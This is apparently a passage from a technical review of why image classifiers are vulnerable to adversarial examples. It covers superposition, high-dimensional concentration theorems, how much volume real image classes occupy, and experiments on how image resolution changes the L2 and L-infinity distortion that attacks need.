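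The first simulation has a similar problem. As d grew, even attacks restricted to the subspace needed a smaller L-infinity change, contrary to the theorem. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to the random way they placed the data in the larger space, which spread the original signal over all the features. Some of the growth in L-infinity vulnerability therefore came from this spreading rather than from the gap.

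They also repeated the simulation with smaller starting weights and with weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training. Either change should remove most of the leftover weights, but the networks became only slightly more robust. This suggests that the shifts, rather than the leftover weights, cause the sensitivity, at least in data constructed to contain such shifts.

Both versions help explain why adversarial training slowed the growth in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Attacked inputs vary in all d directions, so no direction is unused, and training penalises large weights in each. Haldar and colleagues add that filling so many dimensions takes far more examples, which fits Schmidt and colleagues' finding that robustness requires more data. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also saw a sign of this. Their networks' gradients were much larger on unseen pictures than on training pictures,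 and the difference grew in proportion to √d.

### Concepts that share internal directions

In a more recent explanation, the sensitivity comes from how the network represents concepts. Many researchers think that a network represents a concept, such as "has wheels", as a direction in the space whose coordinates are the numbers a layer passes on. A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so a network that represents more concepts than that has to let some directions overlap, which is called superposition. Activating one concept then also slightly activates others. This interference is small on ordinary inputs because few concepts are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly so that their effects add up.

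Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that compress 100 inputs into 20 internal numbers and then reconstruct them. When fewer inputs were active at once, the networks packed in more concepts and generally became more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced the overlap between concepts. They also found indirect signs of less overlap in adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, an image classifier. They couldn't change the overlap directly in a real network, so they can't say how much of its vulnerability comes from superposition.

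Stevinson and colleagues used an artificial task in which each class has its own group of input features, and the correct class is the one whose features have the largest total. Their networks had to compress the input into a few internal numbers. The table gives accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.2.

| Size of the network | 1 class per internal number | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
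| 2 internal numbers | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 internal numbers | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

When the networks had one internal number per class, they could give every class its own direction. In 1,000 attempts, no attack changed the network's answer without also changing the correct answer. The paper concludes that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, though not that it is necessary.

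The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues varied the number of units in the last hidden layer of CIFAR-10 classifiers. With two units, the overlap between classes predicted the pattern of the attacks well (correlation 0.89), but with ten it predicted little (0.16). Yet accuracy under an L-infinity attack of 2/255 stayed between 11% and 14% throughout. Less overlap in the last layer changed what the attacks looked like but hardly reduced the damage, so something else must make these networks fragile.

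The account concerns the number of concepts per internal dimension, so it doesn't directly predict the effect of the number of input features, d. Neither group varied d by itself. If each class has the same number of input features throughout the table above, d grows with the number of classes, and each network in the bottom row has 2.5 times as many input features as the one above it. The network in the bottom row is still more accurate under attack in three of the four columns. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of d either, because the number of internal dimensions also grows.

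Superposition could have an indirect effect, because sharper photographs may contain more concepts worth representing, and these would have to overlap more if the network's internal layers stayed the same size. But copying pixels adds no new concepts, so superposition gives no reason to expect the growth in sensitivity that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured on enlarged pictures. The size of the gradient at the input does explain that growth. Both accounts can hold, because overlap inside a network can determine which internal changes flip the class, while the input weights determine how much the input features must change to produce those internal changes.

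## Does high-dimensional geometry make adversarial examples unavoidable?

The explanations so far attribute adversarial examples to the classifier's weights, its training or the way it represents concepts. In 2018, several groups argued that the geometry of high-dimensional spaces leaves every classifier open to attack, however it is trained. Their theorems are correct, but they assume that inputs are spread widely over the space, and photographs are not.

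### Almost every point is close to half the space

Suppose that the d pixel values of an image are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Half of these images have an average brightness below 0.5. An attacker can move a brighter image into this darker half by lowering every pixel by the same amount. The average brightness has a standard deviation of 0.289/√d, so the amount needed per pixel typically shrinks like 1/√d. The L2 length of the whole change is √d times the amount per pixel. These two factors cancel, so the typical L2 distance to the darker half doesn't grow with d. About 99.97% of all images are in the darker half or within an L2 distance of 1 from it. The distance between two random images grows like √d, so when d is large, nearly every image is much closer to the darker half than to another random image.

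This is an example of concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost all points lie close to any set that fills half the space, whatever its shape. For the cube, *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* proves that the points within L2 distance ε of such a set fill at least Φ(√(2π)·ε) of the cube, which is 99.4% for ε = 1. The proof converts normally distributed numbers into evenly spread ones, which shrinks all distances by a factor of at least 2.5. It then uses the classical theorem that, among all sets with the same probability under a normal distribution, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when expanded by a given distance.

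### From geometry to attacks

A classifier divides the cube into one region per class, and at most one region can fill more than half the cube. If a class's region fills half or less, the points outside it fill at least half, so nearly every point in the cube is close to one of them. An input of this class is safe only if it lies inside the region and more than ε from every point outside it. Such inputs fill at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube.

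The members of the class may crowd into the safe part, but only as far as their density allows. If the density is nowhere more than U times that of an even spread, an input from the class is misclassified or open to attack within L2 distance ε with probability at least

1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

(The published theorem has −2πε² in the exponent, but as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out, its proof gives −πε².)

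For ε = 1 and U = 1, the probability is at least 99.3% for any d. A change of L2 length 1, spread evenly across the features, is 0.018 per feature when d = 3,072, or 4.6 steps of an 8-bit image. When d = 150,528, it is 0.0026 per feature, which is less than one step. The change per feature shrinks like 1/√d, as it does for networks with random weights, but this result covers every classifier.

The 99.3% bound applies only when U = 1, which means the class is spread evenly over the whole cube. A classifier that assigns at most half the cube to that class therefore misclassifies at least half of its members before any attack. Two classes that each fill their own half evenly have U = 2, which lowers the bound to 98.6%. The bound falls to 31% at U = 100 and guarantees nothing once U exceeds about 145.

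The theorem also counts any change of class as an attack, even if the new class is correct. Suppose the two true classes are the darker and the brighter images. A classifier can label every image correctly, yet for 99.95% of images, some change of L2 length 1 alters both the true class and the classifier's answer.

### What the theorem gives for L-infinity

A change of L2 length ε never moves a feature by more than ε, so the same formula holds for an L-infinity budget of ε, although it isn't much use there. At ε = 1 it gives 99.3% again, but an L-infinity budget of 1 covers the whole cube. At ε = 8/255 it gives a negative number. If an L2 budget grows with √d, the exponential term becomes tiny, but an L-infinity budget can't grow with d in this way.

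The sharper formula, Φ(√(2π)·ε), shows that a set filling half the cube expands to at least 53.1% of it under an L-infinity budget of 8/255. No better bound of this kind is possible, because the images whose first pixel is below 0.5 fill half the cube, and the budget adds exactly 8/255 to that share, bringing it to 53.1%. But the same budget expands the set of images with below-average brightness to practically the whole cube when d = 3,072, because 8/255 is six standard deviations of the average brightness. So under L-infinity, high-dimensional geometry alone doesn't determine how much a set expands, because that also depends on where the set's boundary runs.

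Small classes are somewhat more exposed. With 1,000 classes, at least one region fills no more than a thousandth of the cube. If the members of that class are spread evenly over that region, the sharper formula implies that an attack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 succeeds on at least 23% of them, again regardless of d.

*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓ_p-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) proves a similar result for normally distributed inputs. If the features are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, an L-infinity budget of 0.1 brings at least 1.3% of inputs within reach of an error, for any d. A classifier reaches this minimum if its errors depend on a single feature. An L2 budget with the same per-feature distortion has a length of 5.5 when d = 3,072, and it brings at least 99.9%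 of inputs within reach. The L2 budget is much stronger because the attacker can apply all of it to the one feature that determines the errors.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* notes that the L-infinity guarantee is much stronger for data on a sphere of radius 1. This difference is largely due to a change of units, like dividing every input by √d. A typical feature on that sphere has size 1/√d, so a fixed budget of 8/255 is 12 times a typical feature value when d = 150,528. The bound for the sphere doesn't tighten with d when the budget is measured relative to the typical feature value.

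### When only real errors count

Two other results from 2018 use a definition in which an altered input is adversarial only if the classifier is wrong about it. Under this definition, a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples, and the question becomes how far a typical input is from the nearest error.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) study two classes that form concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. They prove that if a classifier is wrong on a share e of the inner sphere, the average L2 distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(1 − e)/√d. For an error rate of 1%, this expression is 0.10 with 500 features and 0.006 with 150,528. The average distance is greatest when all the errors lie in a cap around one pole, but in high dimensions even a cap with a small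 share of the sphere's area reaches almost to the equator, near which most of the area lies.

They trained a ReLU network on this data with 500 features and tested it on 20 million random points without finding an error. An attack that stayed on the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The attack found no errors when there were fewer than 100 features. A simpler network, suited to the task and trained on an unlimited supply of points, learned a perfect boundary. When trained on a million points, the same network had an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰ but still had adversarial examples.

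*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the argument to every space with strong concentration. It counts an altered input as adversarial if the classifier's answer differs from the altered input's own true class. Suppose that the classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, and that expanding any half of the space by a distance b covers more than 99% of it. The inputs farther than b from every error must fill less than half the space, because otherwise expanding that region by b would reach an error. More than half of all inputs are therefore within b of an error, so more than 99% are within 2b of one. For inputs spread evenly over a cube, b is about 1.2, so an L2 budget of about 2.4 raises the error rate from 1% to 99% for any number of features d.

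The same reasoning works when the budget limits how many features an attacker may change, provided the features are independent. Going from 1% to 99% then requires changing at most about 3√d features, or 168 out of 3,072 and 1,177 out of 150,528. Mahloujifar and colleagues also list spheres, normal distributions and the set of all rotations among the spaces that concentrate in this way. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses the geometry of rotations to prove that adversarial examples exist for convolutional networks with random weights.

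### Enlarged digits

When a picture is enlarged by copying its pixels, the theoretical limit on L2 distortion grows in proportion to the picture's side length, as shown earlier. This suggests that adding dimensions does not by itself make a picture harder to defend, or attacks unavoidable.

In 2018, *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* tested this prediction on networks trained on MNIST digits of 28, 56 and 112 pixels per side. After ordinary training, the networks for enlarged digits were far more vulnerable to L2 attacks than the network for the original digits, although the theoretical limit on robustness was higher for them. After adversarial training, the L2 budget needed for a given error rate doubled each time the side length doubled. As the budget grew, the networks also went abruptly from resisting most attacks to failing on most inputs, which the cube theorem predicts.

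The paper suggests from this that the adversarially trained networks may have been close to the fundamental limit. The doubling is weak evidence for that, because any network that treats copied pixels as one would show it, however far it was from the limit. The experiment does establish that the extra vulnerability after ordinary training came from the training, since a different method removed it.

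The paper explains the result through U. Copying pixels makes the class denser within the cube, and U grows just fast enough to cancel the effect of the larger d. (Strictly, exact copies confine the class to a set with zero volume, which makes U infinite.) The paper also attributes the greater vulnerability of CIFAR-10 photographs to their lower density, since they vary more than digits. U is therefore the quantity to measure in real images, rather than d.

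### Classes that fill almost none of the space

Consider a class spread evenly over a box inside the cube. If the box has sides of length s, its volume is sᵈ, so U is 1/sᵈ. For an L2 change with a per-feature distortion of 8/255, the cube theorem gives a guarantee at d = 3,072 only if U is below about 146,000, which requires sides longer than about 0.996. If each side is just 0.5% shorter than the full pixel range, the theorem no longer gives a guarantee. At d = 150,528, the sides must be slightly longer still.

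*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) covers the sphere version of the theorem. It describes the theorem as a statement about measure, not about any particular kind of classifier, and notes that real images may have enough structure to escape it. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) work out what structure that would take. They call a class concentrated if nearly all of it lies in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with d. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such a class "localized", which avoids confusion with concentration of measure.

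Pal and colleagues first prove that localization is necessary. They scale the inputs to fit in a ball of radius 1. If some classifier has an error rate of at most δ under L2 attacks of size ε, then at least one class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in a set of volume at most C·exp(−εd), where C is the volume of the classifier's region for that class. This set is small because the safe inputs lie deeper than ε inside their region, and in high dimensions nearly all of a region's volume is close to its surface. For example, trimming 1% off the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball leaves only about 4 parts in 10¹⁴ of its volume.

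Localization alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could concentrate in the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition. Each class must have at least 1 − δ of its probability mass in its own set, and at most γ within distance 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then there is a classifier with an error rate of at most δ + γ under attack. It assigns each class its own set plus a border of width ε, after removing the overlaps.

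One of their examples puts a class in a small cap around the pole of a sphere, with its density rising without limit towards the pole, and spreads the other class evenly over the rest. U is therefore infinite, so the inevitability theorem gives no guarantee, and a flat cut separates the classes robustly. The cap has a radius of 0.1, and a budget of 0.01 reaches only the outer tenth of the class, for any d. The example is consistent with the earlier theorems, which apply to data with a limited density. The proof shows that a robust classifier exists but doesn't provide a way to find one.

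### How much volume do real images fill?

In 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localization on three sets of images: vegetable seeds, food, and AI-generated pictures grouped by the program that made them. For each class, they computed the principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then drew the smallest box with sides along these directions that contains every image of the class. For a box of volume V, the localization rate is λ = −ln(V)/d, so V = exp(−λd). The table gives the average rate over the classes in each set.

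| Images | 32 pixels per side | 48 pixels | 64 pixels | 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| AI-generated pictures | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

The volume would shrink exponentially with d even at a constant rate, and here the rate rises. For the seeds, the box's typical side length (the geometric mean) falls from 0.45 of the pixel range at 32 pixels per side to 0.05 at 96.

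A class inside a box of volume V must have a U of at least 1/V. The cube theorem then guarantees, at best, a probability of

1 − exp(−d(πγ − λ))/(2π√(dγ)),

where γ is the mean squared change per feature. For large d, this is positive only if πγ is at least about as large as λ. At λ = 0.80 that requires a per-feature distortion of about half the pixel range, and at λ = 2.91 almost the whole range. The attacks in the same study typically needed between 0.001 and 0.01. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about attacks of realistic size on these images, and raising the resolution makes the shortfall worse.

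The exact rates are uncertain. The box has zero volume unless there are more images than features, and a 96-by-96-pixel colour picture has 27,648 features, but each class of seeds has only 300 photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. They describe this as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class. Photographs of new seeds would vary in ways that altered copies of 300 old ones don't, so the true classes probably fill more volume than the estimates suggest. But a box that encloses every image also includes a lot of empty space, which biases the rate downwards.

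The rise with resolution is also partly an artefact of sample size. There are about ten images per feature at 32 pixels per side but just over one at 96, and a sample that small understates how much the images vary in the least variable directions. For independent, normally distributed data, this would add about 0.4 to the rate at 96 pixels and only 0.03 at 32. Altered copies aren't independent, so the real effect could be larger. The theorem is still vacuous for a per-feature distortion of 8/255 at either size, because any rate above about 0.004 makes it so.

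Adding small random noise to every pixel before the attack, as *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* suggests, gives any class some volume, but the bound would still guarantee nothing for a class that varies in few directions. A single image with noise of up to ±8/255 per pixel fills only (16/255)ᵈ of the cube, a rate of 2.8, and such a class would have nearly the same rate.

### Does concentration limit robustness on real images?

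Localization within each class removes the guarantee of attacks, but a robust classifier exists only if the classes are also far enough apart. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this generally intractable to check for real images. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) offers partial evidence, as it argues that images of different categories are separated in L-infinity distance. This condition is fairly easy to meet, since one strongly differing pixel is enough to separate two images. Even so, it means that a classifier that always picked the category of the nearest possible image would withstand any L-infinity budget smaller than half the separation.

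Other researchers have tested concentration directly by searching for a set of errors that expands slowly. If a set containing, for example, 1% of the images stays small when expanded by the attacker's budget, a classifier that erred only on that set would be robust. Gilmer and colleagues tried this on MNIST in 2018 with a half-space along the direction in which the digits vary most. The half-space contained 1% of the digits, and the average L2 distance to it was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3. The geometry of the digits therefore allows a classifier about five times as robust with a similar error rate.

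*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) presented a general method for such searches and found that, in most settings, the best trained models fall far short of the limit that concentration imposes. In 2021, Prescott and colleagues improved the search by using half-spaces, which raised the estimated limit on robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 from about 82% to above 93% under an L-infinity budget of 8/255. They conclude that concentration isn't the main reason classifiers fail on these images.

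Their estimate may be too optimistic as a target. The slowly expanding set can lie anywhere, whereas a real classifier's errors depend on which images are hard to label. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) therefore argues that concentration measured without labels doesn't give a realistic limit. A realistic limit could be well below 93%. If so, the data would explain more of the vulnerability than Prescott and colleagues allow.

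*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives a more recent geometric account, based on the regions that networks learn. It compares the natural images of a class with all the images that a network confidently assigns to that class. In networks trained on datasets including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the assigned images have a dimension orders of magnitude higher than the natural ones. A network that classifies so many unnatural images as cats is likely to have some of them close to any picture of a dog. Natural images can thus be highly localized while the network's regions spread over the rest of the space. This would fit the finding that ordinary networks become easier to attack at higher resolution, even as the inevitability theorems become weaker.

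## What happens when the same images are shown at higher resolution?

Theorems about high-dimensional geometry guarantee nothing about realistic attacks on photographs, so only experiments can show how resolution affects them. In 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues scaled the same pictures down to four sizes, trained separate networks at each size and measured how much an attacker had to change a picture to cause an error. The change needed per pixel fell as the number of features, d, grew, which supports their conclusion that attacks become easier. But the total L2 length of the change usually increased, so attacks with a fixed L2 budget usually became harder.

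### The experiment

The pictures come from the three collections on which the same researchers measured localization:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of dishes in 30 classes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated pictures in 10 classes, one for each program that made them.

The original images are all at least 512 pixels per side. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, so d ranges from 12,288 to 480,000, a factor of 39.

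They used four kinds of network. Three are convolutional networks (MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50) pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the new pictures. The fourth adds a small classifier to CLIP, an image encoder trained on pictures with accompanying text, and keeps CLIP's weights fixed. They trained each kind normally and with each of three defences: adversarial training, JPEG compression of every input, and denoising of every input. Across four image sizes and three collections, this makes 192 models.

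The attack is a form of PGD that stops as soon as the predicted class changes. Its L2 budget of 1,000 never restricts it, because no two 400×400-pixel images are more than 693 apart. The change when the attack stops is an estimate of the minimum distortion. For each model, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report the mean squared change per feature that is enough to make the model misclassify 90% of the images it originally classified correctly.

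### Less change per pixel, more change in total

For the most robust model at each size, the mean squared change needed falls about sixfold on Food-30 between 64 and 400 pixels per side, 15-fold on VegSeed and more than 20-fold on ResynthDB. The L2 length is the square root of this mean times the number of features, d. For Food-30, it rises from √(12,288 × 0.000316) = 1.97 at 64 pixels to √(480,000 × 0.0000568) = 5.22 at 400.

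The table gives both measures. The change per feature is the per-feature distortion in steps of 1/255.

| Pictures and model | Measure | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30, most robust | change per feature | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| | L2 length | 1.97 | 2.71 | 4.12 | 5.22 |
| VegSeed, most robust | change per feature | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| | L2 length | 2.86 | 2.22 | 3.80 | 4.55 |
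| ResynthDB, most robust | change per feature | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| | L2 length | 0.93 | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| ResynthDB, undefended ResNet-50 | change per feature | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| | L2 length | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

As resolution rises, an attacker with a fixed L2 budget does less damage to the Food-30 model, while an attacker with a fixed average change per feature does more. An L2 budget of 3 is enough to defeat more than 90% of the pictures at 64 pixels per side, but fewer than 90% at 400. If the attacker may instead change each feature by 3/255 on average, the attack defeats fewer than 90% at 64 pixels and more than 90% at 400.

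For networks with random weights, the √d rule predicts that the L2 length stays constant and the mean squared change falls in inverse proportion to d, which is a 39-fold drop from 64 to 400 pixels per side. On Food-30, the mean squared change falls much less than that. Over the same range, the L2 length rises in 28 of the 36 combinations of convolutional network (three in all), training regime and collection, stays the same in one and falls in seven.

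All seven are ResNet-50 or MobileNet models on ResynthDB. The mean squared change needed to fool them falls about 130-fold for the undefended ResNet-50 and about 340-fold for the adversarially trained MobileNet, so these models become more vulnerable under either budget. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that dimension may have a stronger effect when a classifier relies on weak cues, as it must to tell which program made a picture. But weak features alone don't explain why a smaller L2 perturbation is enough, because spreading the same evidence over more features leaves a linear classifier's critical L2 budget unchanged. These networks probably learn different and more fragile cues from the larger pictures.

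Some of these changes are too small to store in an ordinary image file. At 400 pixels, the attack on the undefended ResNet-50 changes each feature by only 0.06 of an 8-bit step on average. If the original is an 8-bit image, saving the attacked version in the same format undoes every change smaller than half a step. With the same L2 length, the attacker could instead change about 1,600 of the 480,000 features by one full step each, but this restriction normally makes the attack less effective.

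### What else changes with the size of the picture

The most robust model on VegSeed is an EfficientNet at 64 pixels and a ResNet-50 at the other sizes. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50 alone, the mean squared change falls 5.6-fold instead of 15-fold, and the L2 length rises with each increase in resolution, from 1.72 to 4.55. This network also shows a 5.6-fold fall on Food-30, so its results on the two photograph collections agree more closely than the results for the most robust model at each size do.

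Adversarial training may also have used smaller perturbations per feature on larger images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues generated the training attacks with at most 200 steps and a step size of 0.01. If the step size is an L2 length, as is usual for this attack, no training perturbation could have an L2 length above 2. Spread evenly, a perturbation of that length changes each feature by 4.6/255 at 64 × 64 pixels but only 0.7/255 at 400 × 400. This could explain some of the decline in the adversarially trained models, but not the decline in the undefended ones.

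Models for small pictures are usually less accurate without an attack, but it takes larger changes to make most of their answers wrong. At very small budgets, a model for large pictures can therefore be right more often. The success rate counts only pictures that a model classified correctly before the attack, so it covers a different set of pictures at each size.

This second effect is probably small. Suppose a network classifies 70 of 100 pictures correctly at 64 pixels and 90 at 400, and the 20 additional pictures are all very easy to attack. An attack with a 90% success rate then fails on nine pictures instead of seven, so the threshold among the original 70 moves only from the 90th percentile to the 87th.

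The attack is another source of uncertainty because it can overestimate the minimum distortion. It moves in the direction that increases the loss, which isn't always the shortest way to another class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tuned the step size separately for each model to keep the perturbations small. If the tuning worked better for large images than for small ones, it would exaggerate the trend.

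The CLIP results require the most careful interpretation. CLIP takes images of 224 pixels per side, so smaller images must be enlarged and larger ones shrunk. If the attacker changes the image before resizing, only the attacker's number of features varies, and the network always has 150,528 inputs. If the attacker changes it after resizing, d is the same at every original image size, so the results don't test the effect of d.

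In the first case, the undefended CLIP model receives nearly the same picture whether the original has 256 or 400 pixels per side. Yet the mean squared change an attacker needs falls by a factor of 1.8 to 2.6, depending on the collection, as d rises by a factor of 2.4. The L2 length of the change is nearly the same at both resolutions on VegSeed (0.27 and 0.29) and ResynthDB (0.16 and 0.15). The attacker seems to need about the same total change, averaged over more pixels. If so, the fall in mean squared change is not evidence that the network has become more fragile.

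### Attacks that aim for a particular class

So far, any wrong answer has counted as a successful attack. A targeted attacker must make the model give one chosen answer, such as "pizza" for a photograph of macarons, which normally takes a larger change to the image. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove a limit on how much larger that change needs to be.

Suppose the classifier assigns at least a share V of the cube of possible images to the target class, and the density of the original class is again at most U times that of an even spread. Then, with probability at least

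1 − U·exp(−πε²),

an input from the original class lies within an L2 distance of

ε + √(ln(1/V)/π)

of the target region. The proof expands the target region twice. The first expansion, by the square-root term, is enough to make it fill half the cube. The second, by ε, then covers nearly everything, as it does in the theorem about untargeted attacks.

The square-root term is the extra distance needed to reach a particular class, and it doesn't depend on d. If the target region fills a thousandth of the cube, the term is 1.48. Spread evenly over all the features, this distance is 3.4/255 per feature for images with 64 pixels per side and 0.5/255 for images with 400. The extra distance eventually becomes negligible relative to ε if ε grows like √d, which keeps the change per feature constant, but it stays the same fraction of ε if ε is fixed.

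Like the untargeted theorem, this one guarantees nothing about classes as localized as those of real images. It also requires V to stay above some fixed value as d grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that an accurate classifier has to give each class a non-negligible part of the cube. Their measurements weaken this argument, because a classifier could be accurate on a class that occupies a tiny volume by giving it a region almost as small.

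In their experiments, targeted attacks on the most robust models needed roughly two to four times the mean squared change of untargeted attacks, averaged over target classes. The table compares the smallest and largest images and includes the extra L2 length, calculated from the same figures.

| Pictures | Targeted ÷ untargeted mean squared change, 64 pixels | Same ratio, 400 pixels | Extra L2 length, 64 pixels | Extra L2 length, 400 pixels |
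|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 3.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Food-30 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| ResynthDB | 3.5 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

For the hardest target class, the ratio was between 5.5 and 6.5 at 64 pixels. At 400 pixels, it was 3.2 on VegSeed and 4.4 on Food-30, but still 6.5 on ResynthDB.

The difference in mean squared change shrinks with resolution on all three collections, which the paper presents as agreement with the theorem. However, the extra L2 length grows on two of them. On ResynthDB, the ratio also reaches a low of 2.3 at 128 pixels and then rises. The paper attributes such irregularities to the changes being very small. The step size may also matter, because the researchers tuned it for untargeted attacks but fixed it at 0.01 for targeted ones.

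### From an L2 attack to an L-infinity budget

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues didn't run an L-infinity attack, but their L2 results place loose limits on the L-infinity budget needed for 90% success. If no feature changes by more than ε, the per-feature distortion can't exceed ε either. So, assuming the L2 attack found nearly the shortest changes, the budget is at least the per-feature distortion in the first table. It is at most the largest change the L2 attack makes to any single feature.

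*How Local Is Local Enough?* (2026), a study of how image encoders respond to small perturbations, reports that when changes are random, the largest change to any feature is about √(2 ln d) times the typical change, where d is the number of features. This factor is 4.3 for images with 64 pixels per side and 5.1 for images with 400. If the attack's changes are distributed in the same way, the L-infinity budget needed on Food-30 is between 4.5/255 and 20/255 at 64 pixels, and between 1.9/255 and 10/255 at 400.

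Both limits on the required budget fall at the higher resolution, but the ranges for the two resolutions overlap, so the budget itself might not fall. For a nearly linear network with Gaussian gradient entries, the budget would be 1.25 times the change per feature at both resolutions, and it would fall from about 5.7/255 to 2.4/255. A gradient concentrated on fewer pixels would require a larger budget, and how concentrated the gradient is could vary with resolution.

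### Experiments with an L-infinity budget

The clearest test of how resolution affects the attacker keeps the network fixed. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) examined networks that detect pictures unlike those they were trained on. These networks take pictures of 384 pixels per side, so the study enlarged CIFAR pictures from 32 pixels per side. With an L-infinity budget of 1/255, an attacker did more damage by changing the enlarged picture than by changing the original before enlargement.

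For a fixed network, an attacker who changes the enlarged image can do at least as much damage as one who changes the original before it is enlarged, provided that enlargement fills in new pixels by averaging their neighbours. If every original pixel changes by at most ε, so does every average of them. The first attacker can therefore make every change available to the second, plus many more, because the enlarged image has 144 times as many features.

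Training a new network for each image size also changes how the network uses the pixels. Haldar and colleagues did this on ImageNet and found that a fixed L-infinity budget did more damage at higher resolution. They attacked undefended ResNet-18 networks with PGD at budgets of up to 16/255 and averaged over 30 random starts. Their result agrees with the trend in change per feature that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found.

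Networks trained to resist attacks can behave differently. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) trained networks on attacked images measuring 224 pixels per side, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, and then tested them at other sizes without further training. Every network was most robust at 256 or 288 pixels. The table shows results for the largest convolutional network, a ConvNeXt. The last two columns, calculated from the accuracies, give the share of correct answers that the attack overturned.

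| Pixels per side | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Overturned at 4/255 | Overturned at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 74.1% | 53.0% | 29.5% | 28% | 60% |
| 224 | 75.9% | 56.1% | 30.4% | 26% | 60% |
| 256 | 76.9% | 57.3% | 31.0% | 25% | 60% |
| 288 | 77.7% | 57.2% | 29.8% | 26% | 62% |
| 320 | 77.2% | 56.6% | 27.9% | 27% | 64% |

At a budget of 4/255, the gain in ordinary accuracy from larger images outweighs any extra damage. At 8/255, accuracy under attack is lower at 288 and 320 pixels than at the training resolution. The paper concludes that higher resolution helps less as the budget grows.

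Even at the larger budget, the damage grows much more slowly than the √d rule predicts. From 224 to 320 pixels, √d rises by a factor of 1.43, so under the rule a budget of 4/255 on the larger images should do as much damage as 5.7/255 on the smaller ones. Judging from the network's results at 4/255 and 6/255, that would reduce accuracy to about 46%, but the measured accuracy was 56.6%.

The difference may come from using the same weights at every size. A ConvNeXt averages its features over all positions in the picture before classifying it. A larger picture adds positions to this average, but the weights that process each position don't change, so the largest shift an attack can cause in the average doesn't necessarily grow. A network trained from scratch on larger pictures could learn weights that make the features at each position more sensitive to the attack.

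The same study tested L2 attacks, scaling the budget with the images' side length to keep the change per feature constant. Robustness improved only marginally with resolution. The most stable networks kept nearly the same accuracy on much larger images, whereas the networks of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues lost robustness by the same measure.

Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, found mixed results for models that answer questions about images or caption them. They paired the same language model with two versions of CLIP, for images of 224 and 336 pixels per side, and two versions of SigLIP, a similar encoder, for images of 224 and 384 pixels per side. They used three attacks with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The strongest was Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

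Under Auto-PGD, the higher-resolution CLIP model did better than the lower-resolution one on five of six tasks, while the higher-resolution SigLIP model did better on three and worse on three. But the attack removed most of the models' performance at both resolutions. On one captioning task, the CLIP model's score fell from 116 to 6 at 224 pixels and from 119 to 13 at 336. Differences between such low scores are weak evidence of how resolution would affect damage at a smaller budget.

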